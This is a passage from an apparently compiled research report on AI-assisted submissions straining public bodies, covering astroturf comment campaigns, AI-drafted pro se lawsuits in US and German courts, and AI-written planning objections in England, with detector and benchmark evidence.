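CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign, though he confirms that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier told a trade magazine that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, it needed only about 4% of them to respond, which a genuine campaign might well achieve. The agency examined the emails' language and metadata but did not definitively conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.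 A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of Clevinger's denial. In March 2026, the Sierra Club announced in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* that 22 elected officials had called for a formal investigation.

It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders in the Government Technology reprint thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, advertising his work in a sponsored article, boasted that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But when the Los Angeles Times asked him about the emails, he described them as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules.

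The board was under other pressures too. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that more than 200 people spoke at a hearing, and that the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened on the day of the vote to challenge any such rule in court. Janet Nguyen, who voted no, objected to the cost for homeowners and renters. If two of the seven opponents had switched sides, the rules would have passed. The emails may have persuaded two of them, but no public evidence shows that they did.

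The emails did not stop the board from deciding. It rejected the rules and then voted 7–4 to look at less strict options, though it may have relied on a false picture of public opinion. Federal officials can discount many similar letters because they are looking for arguments, but a board of elected and appointed members reasonably cares how many residents object. A false count can therefore mislead such a board even if nobody spends much time reading the letters.

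Other local bodies have had similar trouble. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent comments submitted in their names to Bay Area air regulators. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. Takemura, who relays both reports, notes that such comments may or may not have involved AI.

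### Washington State's sign-ins

Washington State's legislature lets anyone register online as "pro" or "con" before a hearing. In February 2026 it considered a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million. Before the House hearing, the bill had over 100,000 "con" entries and fewer than 10,000 of any other kind, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular*.

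Some of these entries were false. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, had confirmed more than 100 of them. One "con" entry bore the name of a senator who had co-sponsored the bill, and another bore the name of a union official who said he was asleep when it was entered at 4:32 a.m. The group also found many duplicate names, some entered within seconds of each other. It counted 37,824 such opposition entries across the House and Senate, a figure that appears in Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State's Effort* (2026). Republicans called the talk of bots false and insulting to people who had signed in, and Washington Senate Republicans' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* cited the website's safeguards against automated entries.

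A duplicate name is fairly weak evidence of fraud, because two people can share a name and one person can sign in for more than one hearing. Even if all 37,824 entries were false and belonged to the House hearing, more than 62,000 "con" entries would remain, over six for every entry of another kind. The known duplicates therefore can't explain the lopsided result. The count still isn't a good measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to sign in and a careful fraudster would use each name only once.

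Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, wrote that the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. The published evidence supports automation and impersonation, but not AI writing, because a "con" entry requires no written argument. An AI agent could have filled in the forms and passed the site's bot test, but so could older software or paid workers. Washington Senate Democrats (2026) announced in March that the legislature had passed the tax anyway and sent it to the governor.

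### How much AI is in an ordinary docket?

All these cases came to light because something looked wrong, so they are a poor guide to how common AI is in ordinary rulemaking. Measuring that requires testing comments that nobody had complained about. The Technology Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check every comment from two recent FCC proceedings, one on moving telephone networks to internet technology and the other on rules for satellites.

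The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote from a researcher's prompts, reports that Pangram rated 131 of the 144 comments (91%) as fully human, two as fully AI-generated, and the other 11 as containing some AI text. Pangram also scored overlapping passages separately, flagging 4.6% of them in the telephone proceeding and 1.2% in the satellite proceeding.

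The institute looked more closely at a mixed case, a filing by the satellite company Embratel TVSAT. The opening sections, which covered topics such as foreign ownership and surety bonds, scored as human-written, but many later sections scored above 50% for AI. The institute thinks lawyers probably drafted the core and used AI for more routine material. Yet the passage with the highest AI score (79%) was a five-point proposal for changing how satellite operators report their positions. The FCC might well have to answer a proposal like that even if AI drafted it.

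Two small proceedings can't settle whether AI has flooded public comment. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and the institute acknowledges that flooding is more likely in disputes that attract mass campaigns. The evidence of AI use in those disputes is mostly anecdotal. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that recent energy projects and green regulations have drawn large numbers of comments, often with help from automation and AI.

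Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, and these mistakes matter most when there is little AI text. With a false positive rate of 2%, a detector will flag 200 comments as AI-written in a docket of 10,000 written entirely by people. Companies that sell detectors also gain customers when they find a lot of AI text, so their higher estimates deserve caution until someone independent has tested the software on comments whose authors are known.

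### What a flood could bury

How much a flood matters also depends on how much useful material an agency would otherwise find in its comments. Spangher and colleagues have studied this in the most detail so far. They used language models to split proposed rules, final rules and comments from 2016 to 2026 into individual requirements, specific claims and agency replies. They analysed only one comment from each group of near-copies, so a form letter counted once however many people sent it. They then used software to match the resulting 13.6 million claims to the related requirements and replies. People checked samples from 11 steps of the process and confirmed 95% of the labels.

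About 30% of the comments showed specialised knowledge, for instance by citing statutes or addressing particular requirements. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals was technical. Industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms wrote mainly about legal authority, and labour unions wrote most often about safety.

Agencies seem to have used a good deal of this. Among comments that the researchers matched to a requirement the agency had modified, the agency took wording directly from about 11% for the final rule and adopted another 12% in its own words. For requirements that were new in the final rule, the figures were 26% and 32%.

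These numbers cover only requirements that an agency modified or added, so they don't measure the chance that a comment will change a rule. Agencies left unchanged most of the proposed requirements that made it into a final rule. Human reviewers also confirmed only 80% of the cases that the model had labelled as direct borrowing. Shared wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, because the agency may have been planning it already.

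A study by Love of 854 federal rules, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text, and Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to make a rule easier to defend in court. This is compatible with the larger dataset because Love started with the comments that agencies mentioned and looked for changes, whereas Spangher and colleagues got their adoption figures by starting with the changes and looking for comments.

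Tran and colleagues also collected 13,698 comments on possible AI regulation and excluded 10,452 because comments that short were unlikely to contain much substance. Most of the excluded comments came from individuals. Short comments are quick to read, but if AI turned each one into a three-page letter, staff would have far more to read and might learn nothing more.

### What AI writes when nobody tells it what to say

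Spangher and colleagues also tested what AI itself would contribute. Their benchmark, DOCKETBench, uses 558 federal dockets. They gave five language models the proposed rules, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with 43,371 claims people made about the same proposals.

With a plain prompt, 18–30% of a model's claims matched something a person had said, and the models reproduced 27–40% of the human claims. The share of human claims reproduced rose to as much as 60% when the researchers had a model write as seven different kinds of commenter and pooled the results, mostly because it then wrote several times as much. The models matched people's style much more closely than their claims, since people had also used 65–82% of the models' stylistic habits and ways of framing an argument.

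The content of the claims differed in a consistent direction, as the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini show.

| Share of claims that were | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Procedural arguments | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Arguments about values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Arguments from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

People also concentrated on a few requirements in each proposal, while the models spread their claims over nearly all of them. On points that both a model and a person addressed, most models agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with unions. GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38% of the time. The gap was narrower for the larger GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61% of the time. The researchers suspect that the formal language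 of a proposed rule leads models to write more like lawyers and officials.

More than half of the models' claims addressed a topic that people had raised but made a point that none of those people had made. The benchmark doesn't measure whether those points were any good, so a low match with human comments doesn't show that the claims were poor. Some of the new points could be useful to an agency. But they also take staff more work than repeated points, because staff can't group them with other comments and may have to answer each significant one.

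The results apply to the models tested, the most capable of which was GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers also gave the models very little information. GPT-5's match rate rose from 18% to 25% when they supplied relevant facts and studies from comments on other rules, a bigger improvement than it got from playing a role. People who ask a chatbot for help with a comment can give it much better material. A union official could supply her members' accident records and say which requirement worries them, and the comment might then contain the kind of evidence that the models left out.

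## Are AI-drafted lawsuits overloading the courts?

People without lawyers are filing far more lawsuits in US federal courts than they did before ChatGPT, and their cases generate more paperwork. Yet in data through the end of 2025, the cases took no longer to finish. In Germany, courts that hear disputes over welfare benefits have received a surge of urgent applications, and many judges there blame AI.

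### The rise in self-represented cases

Shah and Levy made the fullest count, analysing more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005 (the US federal fiscal year ends on 30 September). They left out prisoners' cases, which follow different rules, and organised mass litigation, such as thousands of suits over one faulty product.

For almost two decades, about 11% of the remaining cases were pro se. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Pro se cases averaged 23,210 a year up to fiscal 2022 and reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025, an increase of 79%. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly rarer. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were responsible, since only plaintiffs choose to be in a lawsuit.

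Lawyers filed about as many cases as before, so clients don't seem to have left them in large numbers. Shah and Levy can't rule out such a loss, because new clients may have replaced the ones who left.

To see where the growth occurred, they divided 86 types of case into two groups with about the same total caseload, according to how often people represented themselves ("pro se") before AI. The "simple" group includes civil rights cases, which were 51% pro se, and the "complex" group includes patent cases, which were 3% pro se. The pro se share then rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. This fits the idea that AI helps most where writing is the main obstacle. The courts publish standard complaint forms for the types of case that made up about 63% of the simple group, but for none of those in the complex group. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though,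 because anything else that made people more willing to do without a lawyer, such as higher legal fees, would probably also have had the most effect on the types of case where many people already represented themselves.

The rise in pro se cases seems unlikely to have a purely local cause, because in all but six states people filed more of them in fiscal 2025 than in any single year from 2005 to 2022.

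Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 22.3% of federal civil cases between July and September 2025, according to *The New Pro Se*, which has the newest figure. This isn't directly comparable with Shah and Levy's headline figure of 16.8%, because *The New Pro Se* uses a measure that runs higher (19.6% for fiscal 2025 as a whole). The share still clearly grew faster after ChatGPT, rising by about three percentage points a year, compared with less than a tenth of a point a year before.

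Neither study covers state courts, which handle over 90% of US civil cases. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there, because state courts have simpler rules and typically charge about half the federal filing fee. That is plausible for people who sue, but many people without lawyers in state courts are defendants in debt and eviction cases, and the federal data show no growth in defendants without lawyers. AI might instead add to state courts' work without adding cases, by helping tenants file answers in eviction cases they would once have lost by default.

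### More paperwork at the same speed

It is hard to compare how long recent and older cases take because many recent cases haven't finished. Suppose half of all cases end after six months and half after eighteen. Cases filed years ago would have taken a year on average. Of the cases filed nine months ago, only the six-month ones would have ended, so the average for finished cases would be six months. Courts would appear to be working twice as fast even though nothing had changed.

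Shah and Levy deal with this by looking only at what happened in each case's first 180 days and dropping any case filed less than 180 days before their data end on 31 December 2025. The latest full quarter they can use is therefore April to June 2025.

The study then counted 46 million docket entries from the 54 federal districts (out of 94) that publish complete records. These districts have about 80% of pro se cases.

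| Docket entries in a case's first 180 days | Before AI | April–June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pro se case | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Pro se, simple types | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Pro se, complex types | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Average case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

Entries per pro se case rose by 38%, but the total number of entries from these cases rose by 158% per court because there were also more cases. A court that used to receive 100 pro se cases, with 16.9 entries in each, would have had 1,690 entries from them. With 187 cases and 23.3 entries in each, it has about 4,360.

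A docket entry is a rough measure of work, since it can be a sixty-page motion or a one-line notice that reschedules a hearing. Shah and Levy interpret the increase in cases with lawyers as a sign that both sides are writing more. That may be right, since lawyers also use AI, but the figures compare two groups of cases and don't separate the plaintiff's entries from the defendant's within a case.

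Despite the extra activity, the share of pro se cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. Because the courts received far more of these cases, the number that ended within 180 days rose from about 2,000 of those filed in an average quarter before AI to over 4,000 of those filed from April to June 2025. Guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, so they either had spare time or took it from other work.

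This is less reassuring about long cases. Shah and Levy also checked what share of cases ended within a year, but that test can't include cases filed in 2025, when the jump in docket entries first began. If a case filed that year takes three years when it would once have taken two, the delay won't be visible in the data for some time.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Shah and Levy looked for AI text directly in 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. They used Pangram, the same detector the Technology Policy Institute used on FCC comments. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, which suggests that false positives are rare in this kind of document. It flagged 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Because the sample has only 200 complaints per year, the true figure for 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%.

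The sample probably has too many complaints by lawyers and too few by people representing themselves, because it comes from a public archive to which mainly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share of AI-drafted complaints is higher than in the sample. The test also can't show how many of the flagged lawsuits would have been filed without AI.

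Shah and Levy conclude that the pattern is "difficult to rationalize without generative AI playing a role", but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there are no courts without it to compare against. They can compare recent years only with the two decades before, when the pro se share hardly moved, even during the 2008 financial crisis. Their conclusion seems fair, since the timing, the types of case and the detector results all point to AI, but how much of the rise it accounts for is still unknown.

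The federal court in Vermont shows the mechanism most clearly. It used to receive about 45 pro se cases a year and received 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Almost all the new cases asked a judge to order the US immigration agency to decide an application it had left waiting, in some cases for more than two years. Applicants had shared instructions online, and one popular guide recommended drafting the papers with Microsoft's AI assistant, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check them and then filing without a lawyer. They chose Vermont because its court was small and fast. Without Vermont, the national pro se share would have been lower by half a percentage point at most, so these cases don't explain the national trend. They do show how the immigration agency's backlog added to the court's caseload. AI wasn't the only cause, since applicants also needed somebody to tell them that such a lawsuit existed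 and where to file it.

### More citations, more dismissals

In *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson examined the text of 12,842 pro se complaints in civil rights and a broad category of other claims under federal statutes, the two areas where self-representation had grown most. He scored each complaint on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words common in chatbot output, and a varied vocabulary. Complaints above a set score counted as AI-flagged. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also passed that score, so he subtracted them as a baseline. Among complaints not written on a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

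The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in other free-form complaints from the same period. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had finished, compared with 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Plaintiffs rarely won in either group. Only 47 of the flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side, too few to compare win rates usefully.

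Shah and Levy, by contrast, found that the mix of outcomes hardly changed. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals by a judge rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%. Losses at judgment fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. These results show little sign of the weaker claims that the submission model predicts.

The two findings are compatible, and the apparent conflict arises mostly because only about one in six of the finished free-form cases that Cohen-Sasson compared was flagged. If judges dismiss 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the rest, they dismiss 54.9% overall, which is 1.3 points more than if they dismissed both groups at the lower rate. A difference that small would be easy to miss in totals that cover every type of case, and the small rise that Shah and Levy found is in the same direction.

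This comparison does not establish that using AI makes a person's case worse. Plaintiffs in flagged cases were more often first-time filers (79%, against 70% in unflagged cases), who might have done badly anyway. People with weak cases may also rely more heavily on chatbots. The score detects only visible AI style, so a plaintiff who used AI for research but wrote the complaint in her own words would not be flagged. Many recent cases are still open, and if stronger cases take longer, current dismissal rates overstate the final rates for both groups.

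### Germany's social courts

Germany has separate courts for disputes over welfare, pensions, health insurance and disability. Claimants rarely have to pay anything and don't need a lawyer, and the judge must investigate the facts. Writing the claim was therefore one of the few obstacles to suing.

Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts attributed a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI. Published statistics suggest that a rise this large is typical of urgent applications but not of the whole caseload. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) cites a survey by a German judges' journal in which ordinary lawsuits rose 10% in 2025 and urgent applications rose 47%. Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit* reports that the three social courts in Saxony received 8.2% more cases in total.

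A claimant who can't wait for the full case, for instance because she has no money for rent, can file an urgent application for a temporary order. Judges have to deal with these applications before other work, so even a modest number can disrupt a court.

Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) reports that urgent applications to the Duisburg social court, which serves 2.3 million people, rose from 705 to 1,080 in a year, with the increase starting in the second half of 2025. The court thinks AI was a major cause. Many applicants had no lawyer and used chatbots, in some cases because they had poor German or couldn't find a specialist lawyer. Their submissions were often so long that the legal point was hard to find, and some relied on invented rulings.

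The effect on the court's speed was small. Ordinary lawsuits took 13.65 months on average, down from 14.8, and urgent cases took 1.65 months, up from 1.6. The backlog grew by 4.4%. The court finished 8% fewer cases, but it also had 6% less judge time, so output per judge hardly changed. There are some signs that urgent work displaced other work. Judges issued 387 rulings on urgent applications, up from 246, while judgments in ordinary lawsuits fell from 636 to 574.

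The Duisburg court received 10,850 cases of all kinds in 2025, fewer than the 13,812 it received in 2018, years before ChatGPT. Urgent applications about the basic benefit for jobseekers, the largest group, numbered 728 in 2025, compared with 1,273 in 2016. But the court had more judges for its caseload in some of those earlier years, and the older submissions were presumably shorter.

Length may be the more serious problem. Saxony's justice minister has described complaints of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026), and Schmitz and colleagues mention letters of over 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, 300 pages take ten hours to read. The judges' association NRV (2026) notes that courts must also examine AI-generated arguments carefully, so claimants may wait longer.

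Nobody has counted how many submissions AI wrote, so courts that blame AI are relying on their judges' impressions. According to a Bundestag paper, the federal government told parliament that it was aware of AI-written submissions but had no concrete evidence of a current increase outside the social courts. Roloff (2026), in *100 Jahre Arbeitsgerichtsgesetz*, nonetheless describes growing caseloads and longer AI-written briefs in the labour courts. Other factors also add to caseloads. Duisburg's own report mentions that a regional authority changed how it approves assistants for children in nurseries, and most of the resulting cases were urgent.

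The rise has accelerated in 2026. From January to July, urgent cases against job centres, which pay the basic benefit, were up 125% nationwide on the same months of 2025, and ordinary lawsuits were up 19%. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) takes these figures from two welfare groups and a lawyers' association. One of the groups blames harsher decisions by the job centres, but AI could still contribute, because chatbots help people challenge those decisions in court. Christine Fuchsloch, the president of the Federal Social Court, warned in an August interview that the surge could block the justice system (Rath, 2026, *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen*). The reassuring figures on speed all date from 2025, before the steepest part of the increase.

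### What it costs the other side

Kristin White, who defends employers at the law firm Fisher Phillips, estimates that a case against a self-represented plaintiff costs 10–15% more than a typical employment claim. She told Strom (*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, 2026) that these plaintiffs ask for larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over the exchange of evidence. Another defence lawyer, Minh Vu, said she had received replies to her filings within an hour.

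According to Vu, plaintiffs' lawyers used to keep such cases in check by picking cases they expected to win and filing motions that were worth their time. Someone using AI instead of a lawyer has neither constraint, and the chatbot may invent precedents that persuade them they are winning.

The extreme cases are very expensive. One man sued the body that oversees internet domain names and the company Verisign over his claim to web addresses such as "a.com". The law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for time spent looking up fake citations and answering litigation that the judge called "bad faith", and the judge awarded it about $66,000. The man appealed with a 456-page opening brief that consisted mostly of motions he had already filed in the lower court.

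This evidence is thin. It comes from defense lawyers, and White's figure is an estimate that isn't based on billing records. It also compares pro se cases with typical ones, so part of the 10–15% may have existed before AI. Even so, a modest extra cost per case adds up when there are many more cases. Fisher Phillips counted 49% more pro se employment lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024. An employer facing 100 such cases at $50,000 each would spend $5 million. With 149 cases at 10% more per case, it would spend about $8.2 million, and most of the increase would come from the additional cases.

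Public bodies bear these burdens too. Shah and Levy note that many of the fastest-growing types of case, including civil rights and immigration, are often brought against the federal government. An agency that has to defend thousands of lawsuits over its delays has fewer staff to reduce those delays.

Higher costs also raise the settlement value of a weak claim. An employer that expects to spend $60,000 to win a case saves money by settling for anything less, even if the claim is weak.

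### Has more filing meant more justice?

The old system kept out many people with real legal problems. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in its 2022 report *The Justice Gap* that about three-quarters of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in a year, such as an eviction, a debt or a denied benefit. They got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the problems that affected them substantially. Roughly 50 million Americans live in low-income households. By comparison, 18,000 extra federal lawsuits a year is very few, and even if the increase seems overwhelming to a judge, it may reflect only a small part of a need that was always there.

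Germany has a similar shortage. The Bundestag paper cites 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law. Many people who challenge a benefits decision turn out to be right. The groups that Sell quotes found that about a third of lawsuits against job centres that finished in 2025 led to a full or partial correction. Before suing, a claimant normally has to file an objection with the job centre, and about half of the successful objections were due to a mistake or omission by the authority. Obstacles that discourage people from complaining therefore also leave official mistakes uncorrected.

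The increase in filings has probably led to more successful claims, but not a higher success rate. In Saxony, claimants won at least part of what they wanted in 24.4% of rulings on urgent applications in 2025, down from 26.1% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. If the number of rulings there had grown by 47%, as urgent applications did nationally, about 38% more claimants would have won at least something, and about 50% more would have lost.

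The American figures show the same trade-off. Settlements in pro se cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to over 900 by mid-2025, while dismissals by a judge rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. The court records don't show what the settlements were worth. Some will have compensated wronged people who could not have afforded a lawyer, and others will have been payments to get rid of nuisance suits. A plaintiff can also succeed in ways that court outcomes don't record, for example when the immigration agency decides her application because she sued, without a judge ruling in her favour.

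Cohen-Sasson argues that AI has so far done more to help people draft lawsuits than to help them obtain a remedy. He adds that being heard has some value even for people who lose. This seems right up to a point. A tenant may well feel better after having her say, but probably less so if a judge dismisses her case on a technicality that a lawyer would have spotted.

He also doubts that the poorest people have gained most. The proportion of pro se plaintiffs who had the filing fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42% before ChatGPT to 36% afterwards. But total pro se filings rose by 55% over the same periods, so if those rates hold across all filings, the number of plaintiffs with a waiver still rose by about 31%. Poorer people seem to be using the courts more, but better-off people have increased their use faster.

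Some of the burden falls on people who were already waiting. Levy told 404 Media, in *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, that it is an open question whether the change is a net benefit, because easier access to the courts may mean longer waits. Waits haven't lengthened yet in the federal data. In Duisburg, where urgent applications go first, nearly one in five ordinary lawsuits already takes two years or more, and those claimants have the most to lose if urgent cases keep doubling.

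## What has happened to planning consultations, information requests and other public services?

US federal courts and agencies keep unusually complete records, so researchers can at least count what they receive. Most other public services publish much less. Planners, ombudsmen and information officers say AI is adding to their work, but few give figures, and those figures mostly show small changes.

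### How 2,288 services became 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues collected the broadest evidence, a set of 84 surges. They examined the same 13 areas of government, such as tax, immigration and access to information, in 12 countries, including Brazil, Japan and Estonia. For each country and area, a language model with web search listed services that AI might be flooding, for a total of 2,288 candidates. Language models then gathered and criticised evidence on nearly all of them, and a human reviewer kept fewer than 4% of the candidates, spread over 11 jurisdictions.

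The researchers included a case only if it passed three tests. AI had to make submitting easier in a specific way, such as by drafting a complaint that a person could then file online. Demand had to have changed in a way consistent with this. Finally, the public body or a reputable outside source, such as a newspaper or a legal journal, had to have attributed the change to AI. This last test excluded the most candidates. The researchers required it because demand for public services rises for many reasons, including new policies and economic trouble, and the cause can't be identified from a rising count alone. Staff who read the submissions may at least recognise a chatbot's prose.

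Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to assume many independent mistakes across different countries and kinds of service. But the mistakes might not be very independent, because officials read the same news about AI, and managers with backlogs may welcome an explanation that doesn't blame them. The dataset gives good reason to think AI is causing some strain in many places. It can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers collected only positive cases. It also can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases include yearly volumes, and some of those volumes started rising before ChatGPT was released.

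The researchers classed 90% of the cases as qualitative flooding, in which submissions become longer or more complex, and 60% as quantitative flooding, in which a service receives more of them. Half of all cases were both, and only eight were purely quantitative. In 87% of cases, the surge depended on AI's ability to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply, and people mostly did the rest of the process by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own.

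These proportions partly reflect what officials can notice. A forty-page letter about a parking fine stands out, but a benefits form with twelve boxes looks the same whether a person or a chatbot filled it in. If AI led more people to complete that form, staff would see only a higher total and might well attribute the increase to the economy.

### Which services are most exposed

Most of the strain in the dataset is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues consider a few cases more serious: objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and the German social courts. They think these cases share two features. Each successful submission has large consequences, because it is worth money to the sender or obliges the authority to do further work. The services also had few limits on the number or length of submissions, because difficult paperwork had kept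 most people away.

By this reasoning, tax offices should be among the next to see an increase. Where filing a return is optional, people who expect a small refund often don't bother, and AI makes filing much less work. A rule of one return per person per year would at least limit the increase, whereas an office that accepts any number of requests from anyone has no such limit.

The damage from a surge in demand depends on the service's capacity and budget. Standard forms and digital identity systems let computers handle routine cases, whereas a legal duty to answer every request takes up staff time. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of people who have claimed in the past. If AI helped everyone entitled to a benefit claim it, the department could process every form on time and still run short of money. A finance ministry might call this a flood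 of claims, even though the claimants would be legally entitled to the money.

The account is plausible, and it fits the fact that courts and legal services made up 19 of the 84 cases, more than any other area. But Schmitz and colleagues built their full list of risk factors mainly from theory and earlier surges, and they did not score their own cases against it. The list has therefore not yet been tested as a way to predict which services get into trouble.

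### Planning objections in England

Objecting to a planning application in England is free, but companies now sell AI help with it. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes a service called Objector, which charges £45. The customer uploads a planning application, and within minutes the software looks for policy breaches and writes an objection letter and a speech for the committee hearing. A competitor, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99 for a letter.

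The largest figure for a single application is at least 1,588 objections, which Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, attributes to an AI-driven campaign against a scheme in Manchester in 2025. He describes the campaign as confirmed but doesn't name the application or say who confirmed it. A letter-writing campaign without AI could also produce that many objections. Nissa Shahid, who works on digital planning at the engineering firm Arup, told a London Assembly hearing in October 2026 that residents used to share a template and all send it in, and that they now do the same with AI (reported in Osley, 2026, *AI planning tool had ‘personality’ bent on rejecting applications*).

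If the 1,588 Manchester objections were all worded differently and ran to 900 words each, one officer reading 240 words a minute would need about 99 hours to read them, or two and a half of the thirteen weeks a council generally has for a major scheme. If they were close copies, the officer could skip most of that reading. Accounts differ on which is more common. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, says that officers now commonly receive large batches of nearly identical letters full of legal claims. If so, AI campaign letters would be longer than the old template letters but not much harder to sort.

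Some of the worst cases involve one person. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes an application for new homes in the Midlands that drew more than 500 emails from a single resident, all apparently AI-generated. They included an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement. This is an anecdote, and Longwall doesn't identify the scheme, but it shows why the number of objectors can be a poor guide to an officer's workload.

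How much the number of objections affects a decision depends partly on who is deciding. Officers give a point the same consideration whether one resident raises it or dozens do. But Duck, a lawyer who works on land development, warns that a high number of objections can influence elected councillors on a planning committee even when the points are weak or repetitive. An inflated count could mislead them, just as it could mislead the air-quality board in Southern California.

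#### Invented law and fake neighbours

The Planning Advisory Service (PAS), which supports English councils, has published advice for chatbots to follow when they help someone write to a council. Its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* says councils report receiving more and more AI-generated comments, some of which are too long and cite policies or court cases that don't exist, but it gives no figures. Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) relays similar reports of made-up appeal decisions.

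Checking a policy number against the local plan takes an officer time, and councillors mostly can't do it while listening to a speech at a committee meeting. The planning lawyer Sebastian Charles told the Guardian that councillors could easily believe a speech full of made-up case law. None of these reports identifies a planning decision that went wrong because of an invented case. The courts have better records of the problem. Duck cites a barrister's tracker that had logged more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases of AI-invented citations by June 2026, in bodies from the High Court to the tax tribunal, but the two rulings he discusses are about housing, not planning.

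Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, told the London Assembly that he had asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to object to a neighbour's plan for a house at the end of the garden. Both produced four or five pages that sounded good but that he considered "complete rubbish". A human consultant given so little information would have struggled too. A service that reads the actual application should do better. Someone could test this fairly easily by asking planning officers to mark its letters without knowing who wrote them.

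Suspicion of AI can also count against people who write well. When deciding who should pay the costs of an appeal in Wiltshire, the inspector wrote that he had serious concerns that one objector had used AI for his case without declaring it. According to Longwall, the inspector pointed to the document's detail and long citations, and asked how someone who was apparently not a planning professional could have produced it. He may well have been right, but these tools are meant to let amateurs write like professionals, so an inspector who treats professional quality as a warning sign will tend to suspect the people the tools were meant to help. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* (2024), revised in February 2026, allows people to use AI and asks for a short declaration if AI drafted or substantially rewrote the text.

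In the clearest case of fraud, Aldo d'Aponte, who runs Arbitrage Group Properties, pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven from neighbours who did not exist. He received a conditional discharge and had to pay £85 plus a small surcharge, according to Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*. The penalty was so small that embarrassment is probably the stronger deterrent.

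#### Do the tools make planning fairer?

Hannah George, a co-founder of Objector, says that it "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a planning consultant. She has a commercial interest, but people without one make the same point. Duck agrees that developers used to have professional help while residents had none, and that AI has narrowed the gap. In *Are we consulting with people?*, Quartermain, a planner, worries about the workload but also sees value in a tool that gives a resident the confidence to take part for the first time in a system full of jargon.

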